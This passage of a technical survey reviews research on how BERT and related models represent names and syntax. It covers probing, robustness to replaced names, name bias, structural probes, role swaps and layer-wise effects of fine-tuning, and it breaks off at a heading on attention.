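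For many names, the probe needed only the first layer, so the name itself was probably enough to identify the type. Other names required later layers. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled Toronto as a place, and probes on later layers correctly labelled it as an organisation, since it refers to a sports team here. BERT's vectors therefore contain more than a fixed type for each name.

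### How a vector can show the type and still differ between names

Suppose that a vector had only two numbers.

| Name | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 5 | −1 |
| Kendall | −5 | 1 |
| Peyton | −5 | −1 |

A probe that checks whether the first number is positive will separate every company from every person. But a paraphrase classifier that gives any weight to the second number will score Facebook and Microsoft differently, and in a close case it will label them differently. Real vectors have at least 768 numbers, so two companies can differ in many more ways.

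BERT can therefore score well on a probe and still make unstable predictions. The probe shows that BERT has information about a name's type, while consistent replacement tests whether its output depends on anything else about the name. Tenney and colleagues warn that finding a pattern with a probe doesn't reveal how the model uses it.

### Rare names and names in pieces

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested whether BERT has a good general representation of common names but a poor one of rare names. In paraphrase detection, they found no strong correlation between the model's score for a company and the number of training pairs that mention it. Goldman, with four training pairs, scored better than Microsoft, with more than 30. Facebook, which never appears in the training set, scored better than both Microsoft and Google.

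This is evidence against a simple effect of familiarity, but not against the shortcut explanation, which depends on the labels that go with a name rather than how often the name occurs. If most of Microsoft's 30 pairs had the same label, the model could have learned a misleading link between the name and that label, which it had no chance to do for Facebook.

Familiarity seems to matter more in question answering. Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, replaced the names of people, places, nationalities and organisations in SQuAD 2.0 with African ones. BERT-large's exact-match score fell from 79.4 to 71.5 on questions that the passage answers but rose from 82.3 to 87.1 on unanswerable ones, so the overall score fell only from 80.8 to 79.3. The model had become more likely to output "no answer", which is correct for half of the test questions.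 Some of the eight-point loss on answerable questions may come from faulty replacements, since about 11% of the swapped people's names in a hand-checked sample had errors.

Rare names also tend to split into more word pieces. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared names of one, two, and three or more pieces in grammar correction, where the model chooses an edit for every piece, and found no significant difference. They did find individual cases where a piece seemed to cause trouble. BERT splits "Injuin" into *In* and *##juin*, and the model shortened "Injuin Joe" to "Joe", possibly because it treated *In* as a misplaced preposition. Only a few names begin with a piece like this, so the effect could easily be lost in an average over all long names.

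*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests which of two names a text-generating model chooses to complete a sentence. Here too, the number of tokens in a name did not seem to matter. The order of the names mattered most, followed by the gender, age, popularity and race that people associate with them. Models were between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to choose whichever name came first. Neither name was correct, so these preferences are only loosely comparable to BERT's errors.

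### Hiding whole names in pre-training

BERT rarely has to predict the whole of a long name in pre-training. SpanBERT's pre-training hides runs of words and also makes the model predict each hidden run from the tokens on either side of it. If BERT represents names badly because of its pre-training method, SpanBERT should be more stable when names change.

Balasubramanian and colleagues found almost no difference between SpanBERT and BERT. On coreference, SpanBERT's stability was 16.2%, compared with BERT's 12.9%, a difference of seven documents out of 210. On paraphrase detection, it was 89.9%, compared with 86.8%, a difference of seven sentence pairs out of 218. The gap between the best and worst names was also slightly smaller for SpanBERT on both tasks.

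Yan and colleagues, on the other hand, found a clear advantage for SpanBERT when they renamed the answers to TriviaQA questions.

| Model | Original | Names from the same test set | Database names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |
| RoBERTa | 78.6 | 67.8 | 60.5 | 35.6 |
| SpanBERT | 79.1 | 68.3 | 63.1 | 51.9 |

SpanBERT and RoBERTa both lose 10.8 points with names from the same test set. SpanBERT does better only when the names are unfamiliar. In the original TriviaQA answers, 2% of the words in names never occur in a name in the training passages, compared with 83% for database names. SpanBERT seems better at recognising an unknown string as a possible answer, but no less dependent on what it has learned about particular names.

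The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Yan and colleagues averaged five renamings, while Balasubramanian and colleagues looked for the best and worst of 50 names. On coreference, random new names had lowered BERT's average score by only 0.1 points, so there was almost no average loss for SpanBERT to reduce. The tasks also differ, since a question-answering model has to find where a stretch of text starts and ends, which is close to SpanBERT's pre-training task. On SQuAD, where human annotators marked the answers, database names lowered SpanBERT's score by 1.9 points and BERT's by 2.4, so SpanBERT's advantage nearly disappears there too.

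Yan and colleagues then continued SpanBERT's pre-training for 8,000 steps, hiding whole names. This raised its score from 57.9 to 59.3 on SearchQA with database names, and from 51.9 to 55.5 on TriviaQA with random strings. Not all gains were statistically significant. But the same amount of extra training with ordinary masking lowered the TriviaQA score to 48.1, so hiding whole names in training may help a little with very strange names.

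### Recognising a name from its surroundings

Named entity recognition is a more direct test because the correct output is the entity's type. In "The CEO of X resigned", X must be an organisation, whatever its name. A model with a general idea of an organisation should be able to label X even if it has never seen the name.

*Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (Agarwal, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compares how well BERT-large does with the word alone, the context alone, and both. CoNLL and MUC-6 are collections of news text, and the Wikipedia column gives results for models trained on CoNLL.

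| Input | CoNLL | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and context | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |
| Word only | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| Context only | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |

The word is more useful than the context on every dataset, and by far the widest margin is on CoNLL. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the large gap on CoNLL to the overlap between its training and test names, but that can't be the whole reason, because about 64% of the name words in the MUC-6 test set also occur in its training data, almost the same share as in CoNLL. Titles such as "Mr." may explain the gap better. They come before 35% of the people in the MUC-6 test set and fewer than 3% of those in CoNLL, which makes the context much more informative in MUC-6.

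The context-only score is also a rough measure. The researchers obtained it by replacing one word at a time with a symbol the model had not seen in fine-tuning. The unfamiliar symbol probably confused the model, and replacing only one word left the rest of a longer name visible.

Context often isn't enough for people either. Agarwal and colleagues took 200 words that an older network had mislabelled from context alone and asked people to guess each hidden word's type from its context. A majority chose the right type for only 47 of them. Even a general representation of names could not make up for clues missing from the context.

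They argue that part of the problem is "entangled" vectors, which mix information about the name with information about its context. To see how much a better combination could help, they considered a hypothetical system that is right whenever the full, word-only or context-only BERT is right. This raised the score from 92.5 to 96.5 on CoNLL and from 75.2 to 90.1 on Wikipedia. These gains are upper limits, because the hypothetical system gets three attempts at every word. Still, the full model evidently misses some answers that it could have got from part of its input.

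### New names in the same sentences

If BERT had no general representation of a person's name, it should fail badly on names from outside its training data. *Entity-Switched Datasets* (Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues, 2020) replaced every person's name in the CoNLL test set with a typical name from one country, and averaged the results over 20 names. The F1 score for people was 98.2 on the original test set. It rose to 99.1 with common American names and fell to 94.1 with Ethiopian, 92.0 with Indonesian and 89.8 with Vietnamese names. It was 92.3 with a set of difficult American names, some of which are also places or ordinary words, such as Madison and Brown.

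The errors were mostly missed names. With Vietnamese names, recall was 84.2% and precision stayed at 98%. The version of BERT in this experiment ignores capital letters, so it couldn't use them to identify names. It still found about five in six Vietnamese names, which suggests that it has some general representation of a person's name, though one that works better for names from some countries than from others.

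Other tests give far worse results because they search for names that cause errors. Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021), in *Breaking BERT*, tried up to 50 replacements of the same type for each name that BERT had labelled correctly. At least one replacement caused an error for 97.5% of the names in CoNLL and 89.5% in W-NUT, a collection of unusual names from online discussions. As in other worst-case searches, trying many replacements inflates these figures. If each replacement had an independent 7% chance of causing an error, 50 attempts would produce at least one error for about 97% of names.

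On W-NUT and two medical datasets, but not on CoNLL, the successful replacements were rarer in the training data than the names they replaced. This difference in rarity is weak evidence that rarity causes errors, because a name drawn at random from a list will usually be rarer than one drawn from running text. Comparing the successful replacements with the unsuccessful ones would have been more informative.

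Dirkson and colleagues also kept the names and replaced words around them with synonyms. This made BERT completely mislabel 36.3% of the CoNLL names and 42.2% of the W-NUT names, and partly mislabel about half of the names. Changing a single word was usually enough, and that word was often a verb within two words of the name. Some of the new sentences were odd, such as those with "salubrious" in place of "healthy", and human judges found them less grammatical than the originals. Even so, these changes would not have affected a model that only recognised memorised names.

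Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *RockNER*, made both kinds of change to OntoNotes, a dataset with finer types of names. They replaced each name with one from the same narrow class in the Wikidata database, so that Beijing became Bari, another big city. In the context, they replaced words with less likely ones that BERT suggested.

| Model | Original | New names | New context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
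| BERT | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the models memorise names and don't reason from context. This conclusion is too strong because of how they chose the replacement names. They put people's names together at random, but for other entities they kept only names that the tested models mislabelled when the name stood alone. Those names were therefore misleading or uninformative by design. RoBERTa's 29-point drop shows how often context fails to correct the wrong label the model gives a name on its own, not how well the model handles an average new name.

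### When the context contradicts the name

*Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) tested the same question with real sentences. Its test, NRB, has 5,275 Wikipedia sentences, each containing a name used in a less common sense, such as Obama for the city in Japan. The researchers chose sentences that a standard program confidently mislabelled but a simple program labelled correctly from the nearby words alone. A control set uses the same names in their expected sense, such as Obama for the president.

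| Model trained on CoNLL | CoNLL test set | Control set | NRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older network with BERT's vectors as input | 91.9 | 98.1 | 38.3 |
| Fine-tuned BERT-large | 92.9 | 98.5 | 75.6 |
| The same with three changes to fine-tuning | 92.8 | 97.9 | 89.7 |

The "BERT" here is SpanBERT, so the original BERT might score differently. When the name suggests one type and the context another, the fine-tuned model follows the context about three times out of four. Ghaddar and colleagues also fine-tuned a network of the same design with mostly random weights, and it scored as low on NRB as the older networks. They conclude that the model learns to use context mainly by predicting hidden words in pre-training.

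The last row is the best evidence against attributing all the errors to pre-training. The three changes hid some names during fine-tuning, added misleading noise to the vectors of others, and kept the lower half of the network fixed. None of them added outside data, yet together they removed more than half of the model's errors on NRB. The pre-trained model must already have had most of what it needed to label these names from context. Ordinary fine-tuning did little to encourage this, since the CoNLL score was the same whether or not the model used context.

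### Names that are too much alike

A representation of names can also be too general. In algebra, x and y can both stand for any number, but replacing x with y changes an equation. A model likewise has to recognize Kendall and Peyton as names while still distinguishing the two people.

Mitra and colleagues suggest that this is why two older networks, ESIM and DecAtt, predicted that "Kendall moved to the hallway" implies "Peyton moved to the hallway". Both networks compare each word of one sentence with each word of the other by multiplying their vectors. Suppose the vector for Kendall is (3, 1) and the vector for Peyton is (3, 0.9). Kendall scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 with itself and 3 × 3 + 1 × 0.9 = 9.9 with Peyton. The other words match exactly, so the scores are almost the same as for two identical sentences.

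Their solution adds a check of whether the two words have the same spelling:

new score = λ × vector score + (1 − λ) × match

The match is a fixed number w if the spellings are the same and 0 if they differ. The network learns the weight λ from the types of the two words, so it can rely more on spelling for names than for ordinary words. With λ = 0.5 and w = 10, Kendall still scores 10 with itself but only 4.95 with Peyton.

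When ESIM was trained on pairs with changed names, the spelling check raised its accuracy on such pairs from 52.0% to 92.6%. Without that training, the check made no difference to ESIM and lowered DecAtt's score. DecAtt reached 88.4% with the training alone. Similar vectors can therefore make the two names harder to tell apart, but the networks also needed training examples in which the difference mattered.

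Mitra and colleagues did not examine BERT's vectors, so it isn't clear that the explanation applies to BERT. BERT's accuracy on changed names rose sharply after extra training, even without a spelling check, which suggests that its vectors for different names differ enough for the task. Some of its errors resemble ESIM's. For example, the coreference model confused the renamed ambassador with Speaker Gingrich. But it had distinguished the two men under their original names, so a general tendency to confuse names can't fully explain the error.

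## The view that models represent sentence structure, mostly in their middle layers

A model that can tell Kendall from Peyton must still work out which of them lent the bicycle. In English this depends on syntax, the rules by which words combine into phrases and sentences. Many researchers think that BERT learns a good deal of syntax in pre-training, without being given any grammatical analysis. If they are right, its errors on role swaps would suggest that it has syntactic information but makes little use of it. But that argument needs evidence about the part of syntax that a role swap changes, which the best-known probe does not measure.

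Most of this research uses dependency trees. In these, one word, usually the main verb, is the root, and every other word attaches to exactly one word, called its head. In "Kendall lent Peyton a bicycle", the root is "lent". "Kendall", "Peyton" and "bicycle" attach to "lent", and "a" attaches to "bicycle". Each link also has a label, such as subject for "Kendall", indirect object for "Peyton" and direct object for "bicycle".

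Learning to predict words could plausibly teach a model some sentence structure, because structure helps with prediction. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an introduction for general readers by the computer scientist John Hewitt, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food." It contains the words "the store was out of food", but the chef had run out, not the store. A model that connects "was" with "chef" can better predict what comes next, for instance that the chef buys ingredients and goes back to the restaurant.

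### Choosing the right form of a verb

A present-tense English verb agrees with its subject even when another noun comes between them. In "The authors beside the chef laugh", the verb is plural to agree with "authors", although "chef" is closer. In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) masked the verb in sentences like this and checked whether BERT scored the correct form higher than the incorrect one. He used the pre-trained models without fine-tuning, so their ability to handle agreement came from predicting masked words.

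On Wikipedia sentences with one to four misleading nouns between subject and verb, BERT-base and BERT-large chose the right verb form 96% or 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But BERT was pre-trained on Wikipedia, and word meanings can also help identify the subject, since a dog is more likely than a tree to bark. A second test therefore used nonsense sentences, made by replacing the nouns, verbs and other content words with random words of the same grammatical type. BERT-base still chose the right form in 83% of the 383 pairs, and BERT-large in 80%.

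On manually written sentences in which a phrase like "beside the chef" separates subject and verb, both models scored 85%, the same as people in an earlier study. An older recurrent network had scored 57%. Goldberg warns that the comparison isn't exact, because BERT's input also included the words after the verb and he had to drop some of the sentences.

These scores are hard to explain if BERT uses only the nearest noun. But agreement is a limited test, because a model can pass it by identifying only whether the subject is singular or plural. Kendall and Peyton are both singular, and "lent" has the same form for any subject, so a model could score perfectly on agreement without being able to identify which of the two lent the bicycle.

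### Finding a tree in the distances between vectors

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole trees instead of single links. They used the tree distance between two words, which is the number of links on the path from one to the other. The distances between all pairs of words are enough to rebuild the tree, because words at distance 1 are linked. So if the distances between BERT's vectors matched the tree distances, the vectors would encode the tree.

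The raw vectors are unlikely to match, because they also contain information about meaning, tense, spelling and much else. Hewitt and Manning therefore looked for a matrix B that keeps the part of each vector related to the tree and discards the rest. If hᵢ and hⱼ are BERT's vectors for words i and j, the squared distance between them after this step is

d_B(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

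Training adjusts B to bring these numbers as close as possible to the tree distances d_T:

minimise over B: Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | d_T(i, j) − d_B(i, j)² |

The outer sum runs over the training sentences s, and the inner sum over all pairs of words in a sentence. Dividing by the square of the sentence's length |s| stops long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating. BERT's weights stay fixed, and the same B applies to every sentence.

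Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice, and left open why. The bicycle sentence shows one reason. Kendall, Peyton and the bicycle are each one link from "lent" and two links from each other. With ordinary distances, "lent" would have to lie exactly halfway between Kendall and Peyton, and also exactly halfway between Kendall and "bicycle". That would put Peyton and the bicycle at the same point. Squared distances avoid the problem if each link has its own direction, at right angles to all the others:

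| Word | Position after applying B |
|---|---|
| lent | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Kendall | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Peyton | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| bicycle | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| a | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

The difference between the vectors for "Kendall" and "a" is (1, 0, −1, −1). Its squared length is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which equals the number of links on the path from "Kendall" through "lent" and "bicycle" to "a". By Pythagoras' theorem, the same construction works for any tree.

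Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probe on news sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection with hand-checked grammatical analyses. For each test sentence, they computed the distance between every pair of words, connected the words by the shortest set of links that reaches every word, and counted how many of these links were in the correct tree.

| Source of the distances | Correct links | Root found |
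|---|---|---|
| Every word linked to the next one | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| The same vectors after an untrained network layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 90.1% |

ELMo is a slightly older pre-trained network that reads text with recurrent layers. The last column comes from a second probe. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) explains that distances can show that two words are linked but not which of them is the head. The second probe trains another matrix, B, so that the squared length of Bhᵢ matches the depth of word i, which is its number of links from the root. Of two linked words, the one closer to the root is the head.

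The third row, a network with random weights, is the right baseline for judging the BERT scores. It gets about 60% of the links right because many English words are linked to their neighbours. BERT beats it by 20 to 23 points, a big difference that can't come from the probe, which is the same in every row. But BERT-base still gets one link in five wrong.

The probe may have caused some of those errors. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the probe with a conventional parser of the same size, and the parser recovered trees more accurately in seven of nine languages. Hewitt and Manning expected that a deep network would also do better than their probe, but they chose a simple one because they were testing a strict claim about the geometry of the vectors. Rogers and colleagues point out in their survey that a more powerful probe makes it less clear how much of the result comes from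 BERT.

The tree takes up little of the available space. Hewitt and Manning could limit the output of B to 64 or 128 numbers without losing accuracy, although BERT-base's vectors have 768 numbers and BERT-large's have 1,024. Rogers and colleagues report that the best layers were 6 to 9 of the 12 in BERT-base and 14 to 19 of the 24 in BERT-large. People usually call these the middle layers, though they lie mostly in the third quarter of the network.

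### What happens to the tree when the names swap

These are the tree distances in "Kendall lent Peyton a bicycle", with the names identified only by their position:

| | First name | lent | Second name | a | bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| lent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second name | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| a | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| bicycle | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

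The table is the same for "Peyton lent Kendall a bicycle", because the two sentences have trees of the same shape, with only the two names swapped. This is true of any swap that leaves the grammar intact.

In this sentence, the distances don't show who lent the bicycle, even if we follow the names instead of the positions. The lender and the borrower both attach directly to "lent", so each is one link from the verb, two from "bicycle" and three from "a". Kendall's distances are therefore the same whether Kendall lends or borrows. Both names are also at depth 1, so the depth probe can't distinguish them either. In the worked positions above, Kendall and Peyton could swap coordinates without changing any of the distances.

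In other sentences, swapping the names does change their distances. In "Kendall's sister met Peyton", Kendall is two links from "met", because the name attaches to "sister". In "Peyton's sister met Kendall", Kendall is one link from "met". The probe could detect this change, but not the difference between a lender and a borrower.

A model could thus get a perfect score on the bicycle sentence if its vectors encoded only that two names attach to "lent". BERT could still encode the names' roles, because the probe discards any information it doesn't need to match the distances.

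It could even be in the part that the probe keeps. In the worked positions, the step from "lent" to "Kendall" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the step from "lent" to "Peyton" is (0, 1, 0, 0), so they have the same length but different directions. If the first direction always stood for a subject and the second for an indirect object, the direction would identify the lender. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) follows up this idea by studying the transformed vectors themselves, not just the distances between them, to look for dependency labels that the probe was never trained on. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that distances were not designed to capture the type and direction of a link, and proposes a probe that uses both the distance and the direction between two vectors.

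### Probes that can detect the swap

A probe can detect a role swap only if it predicts something that the swap changes, such as dependency labels or semantic roles. A semantic role is the part a participant plays in the event, whatever the grammar of the sentence.

| Sentence | Kendall's grammatical function | Kendall's semantic role |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall lent Peyton a bicycle | Subject | Lender |
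| Peyton lent Kendall a bicycle | Indirect object | Borrower |
| Peyton was lent a bicycle by Kendall | Follows "by" | Lender |

The most direct test of grammatical function comes from Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters*. For each layer of BERT-base, they trained a small network, called a probe, to tell subjects from direct objects using the vectors for 864 nouns of each kind. This showed where in the model the information appeared.

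A noun's meaning often suggests its grammatical role. A chef is more likely to chop an onion than the reverse, so a probe can guess that "chef" is the subject without using the rest of the sentence. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore separated nouns whose starting vector suggested the right role from those whose starting vector suggested the wrong one. The probes classified the first group accurately from the start. For the second group, probes on the early layers mostly gave the answer that the word itself suggested, and accuracy rose only gradually over the first half of the network. Because the first group is much larger in ordinary text, an average over all nouns overstates how well the early layers represent syntax.

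They then swapped the subject and object in real sentences, turning "The chef chopped the onion", for example, into "The onion chopped the chef". The two versions contain the same words, so a probe can get both right only if BERT's vectors reflect word order. Probes on the higher layers got both right with high accuracy, even though they had been trained only on normal sentences.

A simple rule, such as treating the earlier noun as the subject, might give the same result. To check this, Papadimitriou and colleagues scrambled the sentences so that no word moved more than two places, and trained new probes on them. The new probes did no better than chance on nouns in unexpected roles. The check is imperfect because moving words by two places can also reverse the order of two nearby nouns. But the swap experiment is good evidence that pre-trained BERT represents the kind of change it later fails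 on. Kendall and Peyton are equally likely lenders, so only word order shows which of them is the lender.

Denning and colleagues seem to contradict this. They compared sentences like "The lawyer saved the author" and found little trace of who saved whom. For a second, harder experiment, they wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 constructions, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man." A classifier had to decide whether two sentences agreed about who gave and who received. They always tested it on constructions missing from its training data, so it couldn't rely on tricks such as looking for the word "by".

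The classifier was mostly less than 60% accurate when it used the models' internal vectors, compared with 50% for guessing. This was true of BERT and GPT-2, and also of Llama 2 and Persimmon, which are more than 60 times larger. The classifier was 79% accurate when it used the attention weights from a single head in BERT's eleventh layer. In that head, the verb gave more weight to the giver than to the recipient in most of the constructions. For comparison, about 70% of people rated sentences with the same giver as more similar than sentences with the roles reversed.

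The two studies can both be right because they tested different vectors for different information. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested the noun's own vector for its grammatical function. Denning and colleagues tested a single vector for the whole sentence, which in BERT is the CLS token's vector, for a role that stays the same when the grammar changes. The noun vectors may reliably encode which noun is the subject, while the sentence vector contains very little about who gave what to whom. This matters for names because a paraphrase classifier usually starts from the CLS vector, although fine-tuning can change what that vector contains. A relation classifier that uses the vectors next to the two names may have an advantage.

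### Finding the layer where information appears

Tenney and colleagues used edge probing, the method behind their probe for the types of names discussed earlier, to compare different kinds of linguistic information. The classifier can also take the vectors for two stretches of text and predict how they are related, such as the role "Kendall" plays in "lent". Their eight tasks include dependency labels and semantic roles, so edge probing can in principle detect a role swap. But their examples came from ordinary text, where many roles can be guessed from the words alone.

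They used two measures to find out which layers matter for a task. For the first, the classifier receives a weighted sum of all the layers,

h = γ Σₗ sₗ h⁽ˡ⁾

where h⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector from layer l and the weights sₗ add up to one. The classifier learns the weights, along with the scaling factor γ, as it learns the task. The average Σₗ l·sₗ, called the centre of gravity, shows which part of the network it relies on most.

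The second measure uses a series of classifiers. The first receives only the starting vectors, which contain no context, and each later one receives one more layer. If Δₗ is the improvement from adding layer l, then

expected layer = Σₗ l·Δₗ / Σₗ Δₗ

Suppose the score is 60 with the starting vectors and rises to 80, 85 and 90 as three layers are added. The improvements are 20, 5 and 5, so the expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 5) / 30 = 1.5. The score is highest at layer 3, but the expected layer is much lower because most of the improvement comes at layer 1.

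Both measures gave the same order of tasks in BERT-large: parts of speech first, then phrases, dependency labels, semantic roles and finally coreference. The order was much the same in BERT-base, and each task had a similar relative position in the network. Information about syntax was usually concentrated in a few layers, while information for some of the tasks that depend more on meaning was spread almost evenly across all layers.

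But the two measures point to different layers. For many tasks, most of the improvement came in the first seven of the 24 layers, while the learned weights were concentrated between layers 9 and 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early improvement to shortcuts that solve the easy examples, and think the difficult ones need later layers. The results for chefs and onions support this explanation. When two people swap roles, the words offer no shortcut, so layers 9 to 20 are probably the better guide to where the information is.

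Several other early studies also found the most syntactic information around the middle of the network. In one from 2019, which Rogers and colleagues summarise, Lin, Tan and Frank found that around layer 4 of BERT-base, probes became worse at recovering a word's position in the sentence and better at finding the subject and the main auxiliary verb. The two bicycle sentences initially differ only in word position, so if that information fades, the role swap could be lost unless the model represents who lent and who borrowed in some other way.

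Liu, Gardner and colleagues, also in 2019, tested vectors from single layers on a range of tasks. Vectors from the middle layers did best overall and transferred best between tasks. Rogers and colleagues think this is because the last layers specialise in predicting masked words. In their survey, they also credit Goldberg with finding that models handle subject-verb agreement best around layers 8 and 9, but his paper reports scores only for the complete models.

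All these probes learn from trees or labels produced by linguists, so some of the knowledge could come from the probe's training. Perturbed masking, which Wu, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs no such training. To measure how much "lent" matters to "Kendall", it first masks "Kendall" and records the vector that BERT produces in its place. It then masks "lent" as well and checks how far that vector moves. Repeating this for every pair of words gives a table of influences, from which a standard algorithm can build a tree. Words in the same part of the grammatical tree tended to influence each other more. Wu and colleagues concluded that BERT learns some syntax by itself, but that this syntax doesn't closely resemble the trees linguists draw. A table of influences gives the strength of a connection but not its type, a limitation it shares with a table of distances.

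### A strict pipeline or a gradual change

Older language software worked in the same order that Tenney and colleagues found in BERT. It first labelled parts of speech, then analysed the grammar, then dealt with meaning. They therefore described BERT as rediscovering this "pipeline". Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) found a similar order, with surface features such as sentence length in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top.

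Their own results don't fit it very well. Rogers and colleagues point out that performance was best in the last layer for only one of the tasks about meaning. For three others, it peaked around the middle layers and then fell considerably.

The studies also disagree about chunking, or dividing a sentence into short phrases such as "a bicycle". Jawahar and colleagues found the lower layers most useful for this, and Tenney and colleagues also place basic syntax early. Liu and colleagues found the middle layers best for both chunking and parts of speech. The three studies used different tasks, which may be the whole explanation, but the choice of measure could also contribute. In the invented example with scores from 60 to 90, the best layer is 3 but the expected layer is 1.5.

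Tenney and colleagues themselves say that the pipeline holds only on average. In a sentence that begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the early layers represent "today" as a date. Later layers represent "china today" as the name of a television network, and the probe's predictions for its part of speech, type and role all change. In a strict pipeline, the part of speech would be settled before the later steps. Niu, Lu and Penn argued in 2022 that the change from layer to layer is gradual and overlapping, which fits the evidence better than a strict pipeline does.

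*Derivational Probing* (2025) traces how the tree takes shape by using the structural probe to compute the expected layer separately for different parts of the tree. The test sentences are single clauses from Wikipedia. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the links inside short phrases appeared first, and the links between the main verb and the words that depend on it appeared later. In the bicycle sentence, BERT would link "a" to "bicycle" before linking "lent" to the two people. In the text-generating GPT-2, both kinds of link appeared at about the same layers.

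The paper also suggests that there is a best time for connecting the verb to its subject. In a test of subject-verb agreement on 1,000 sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes," BERT-base preferred the correct verb in 984 and BERT-large in 983. When BERT-base failed, it had usually linked the verb to its subject too early, while BERT-large had usually done so too late.

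This is thin evidence, because it rests on 16 errors by one model and 17 by the other, and the two sets point in opposite directions. The published examples also don't fit the explanation well. For example, BERT-base got "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes" wrong, but both nouns are plural, so linking the verb to the wrong noun could not have caused the error. The main finding, that phrases come before clauses in BERT, doesn't depend on these sentences.

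### The evidence from 337 articles

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer models, with more than 3,000 results. Fifty-six of the articles used probes and reported which part of the network gave the best results, most often the middle layers. They caution that the line between "middle" and "upper" is partly subjective and differs between studies. Most of the studies describe syntax as stronger in the middle layers, not as absent elsewhere.

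They also sorted 147 probing studies by outcome. In 85% of them, the probes recovered the syntactic information the researchers were looking for, and the rest had mixed results or failed. Part of this success may reflect publication bias, since researchers are less likely to publish a probe that finds nothing. The studies also aren't independent of each other, because BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results in the review, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. English was the only language in 69% of the articles. The finding is therefore well established for BERT in English, the case that matters most for the failures with names, but less certain for other models and languages.

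Researchers have started to study newer models, often with the same tools. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains Hewitt and Manning's probe on every layer of large language models, limiting the output of B to 64 numbers. It then compares the distances between words in different constructions to look for grammatical differences that ordinary dependency trees leave out. The choice of tree matters for all these probes because they can find only the kind of structure they were trained to find.

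The review's most important result for role swaps is that probes succeed on some phenomena where models' behaviour is weaker. On BLiMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, the typical model scored above 85% on every kind of agreement. It scored below 75% on most phenomena where grammar and meaning interact, such as which pronouns can refer to whom and what kinds of subject and object a verb allows. Probes succeed about equally often on all of these phenomena. Graichen and colleagues take this as a sign that a successful probe doesn't reliably measure how good a model's knowledge of syntax is, or whether the model uses it. Deciding who lent what to whom also requires grammar and meaning together, so models probably do worse on it than their probes would suggest.

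## What fine-tuning changes and why the final layers change most

Most of the probes that found syntax in the middle layers tested pre-trained BERT without fine-tuning, whereas the models that fail to detect a role swap have usually been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning might have erased the syntactic information, or it might have left that information intact and trained the model to classify without using it. To find out, researchers compare each layer of the same network before and after fine-tuning. Most of the change is near the output, but how to interpret this is less clear.

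### Two jobs for the same layers

Rogers and colleagues call the final layers the most task-specific. After pre-training, these layers are specialized for predicting masked words, and fine-tuning adapts them to the new task.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, studied how the pretraining task affects a token's vector. They trained six-layer transformers on text from a translation dataset, one of them by masked-word prediction. At each layer, they estimated how much a token's vector reveals about which token was in the input. In the masked-word model, this information declined through the lower layers as the vectors took in context and became more general, then recovered in the top two layers.

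When Voita and colleagues looked only at tokens they had replaced with random ones, information about the random token declined from layer to layer while information about the correct token increased. The top layers were therefore not simply copying the input. Information about a word's grammatical category also weakened towards the top, which fits the finding that syntax is most prominent in the middle layers.

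Rare tokens changed more than common ones in the top layers, presumably because their identity is harder to rebuild. The same could be true of names, most of which are rare. But the estimates of token identity used only the 1,000 most frequent tokens, and the models were half as deep as BERT-base. If BERT works the same way, a name's identity is already prominent in the final vectors when fine-tuning begins, so the new classifier could link names to labels without much change to the layers below it.

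### Changes in attention

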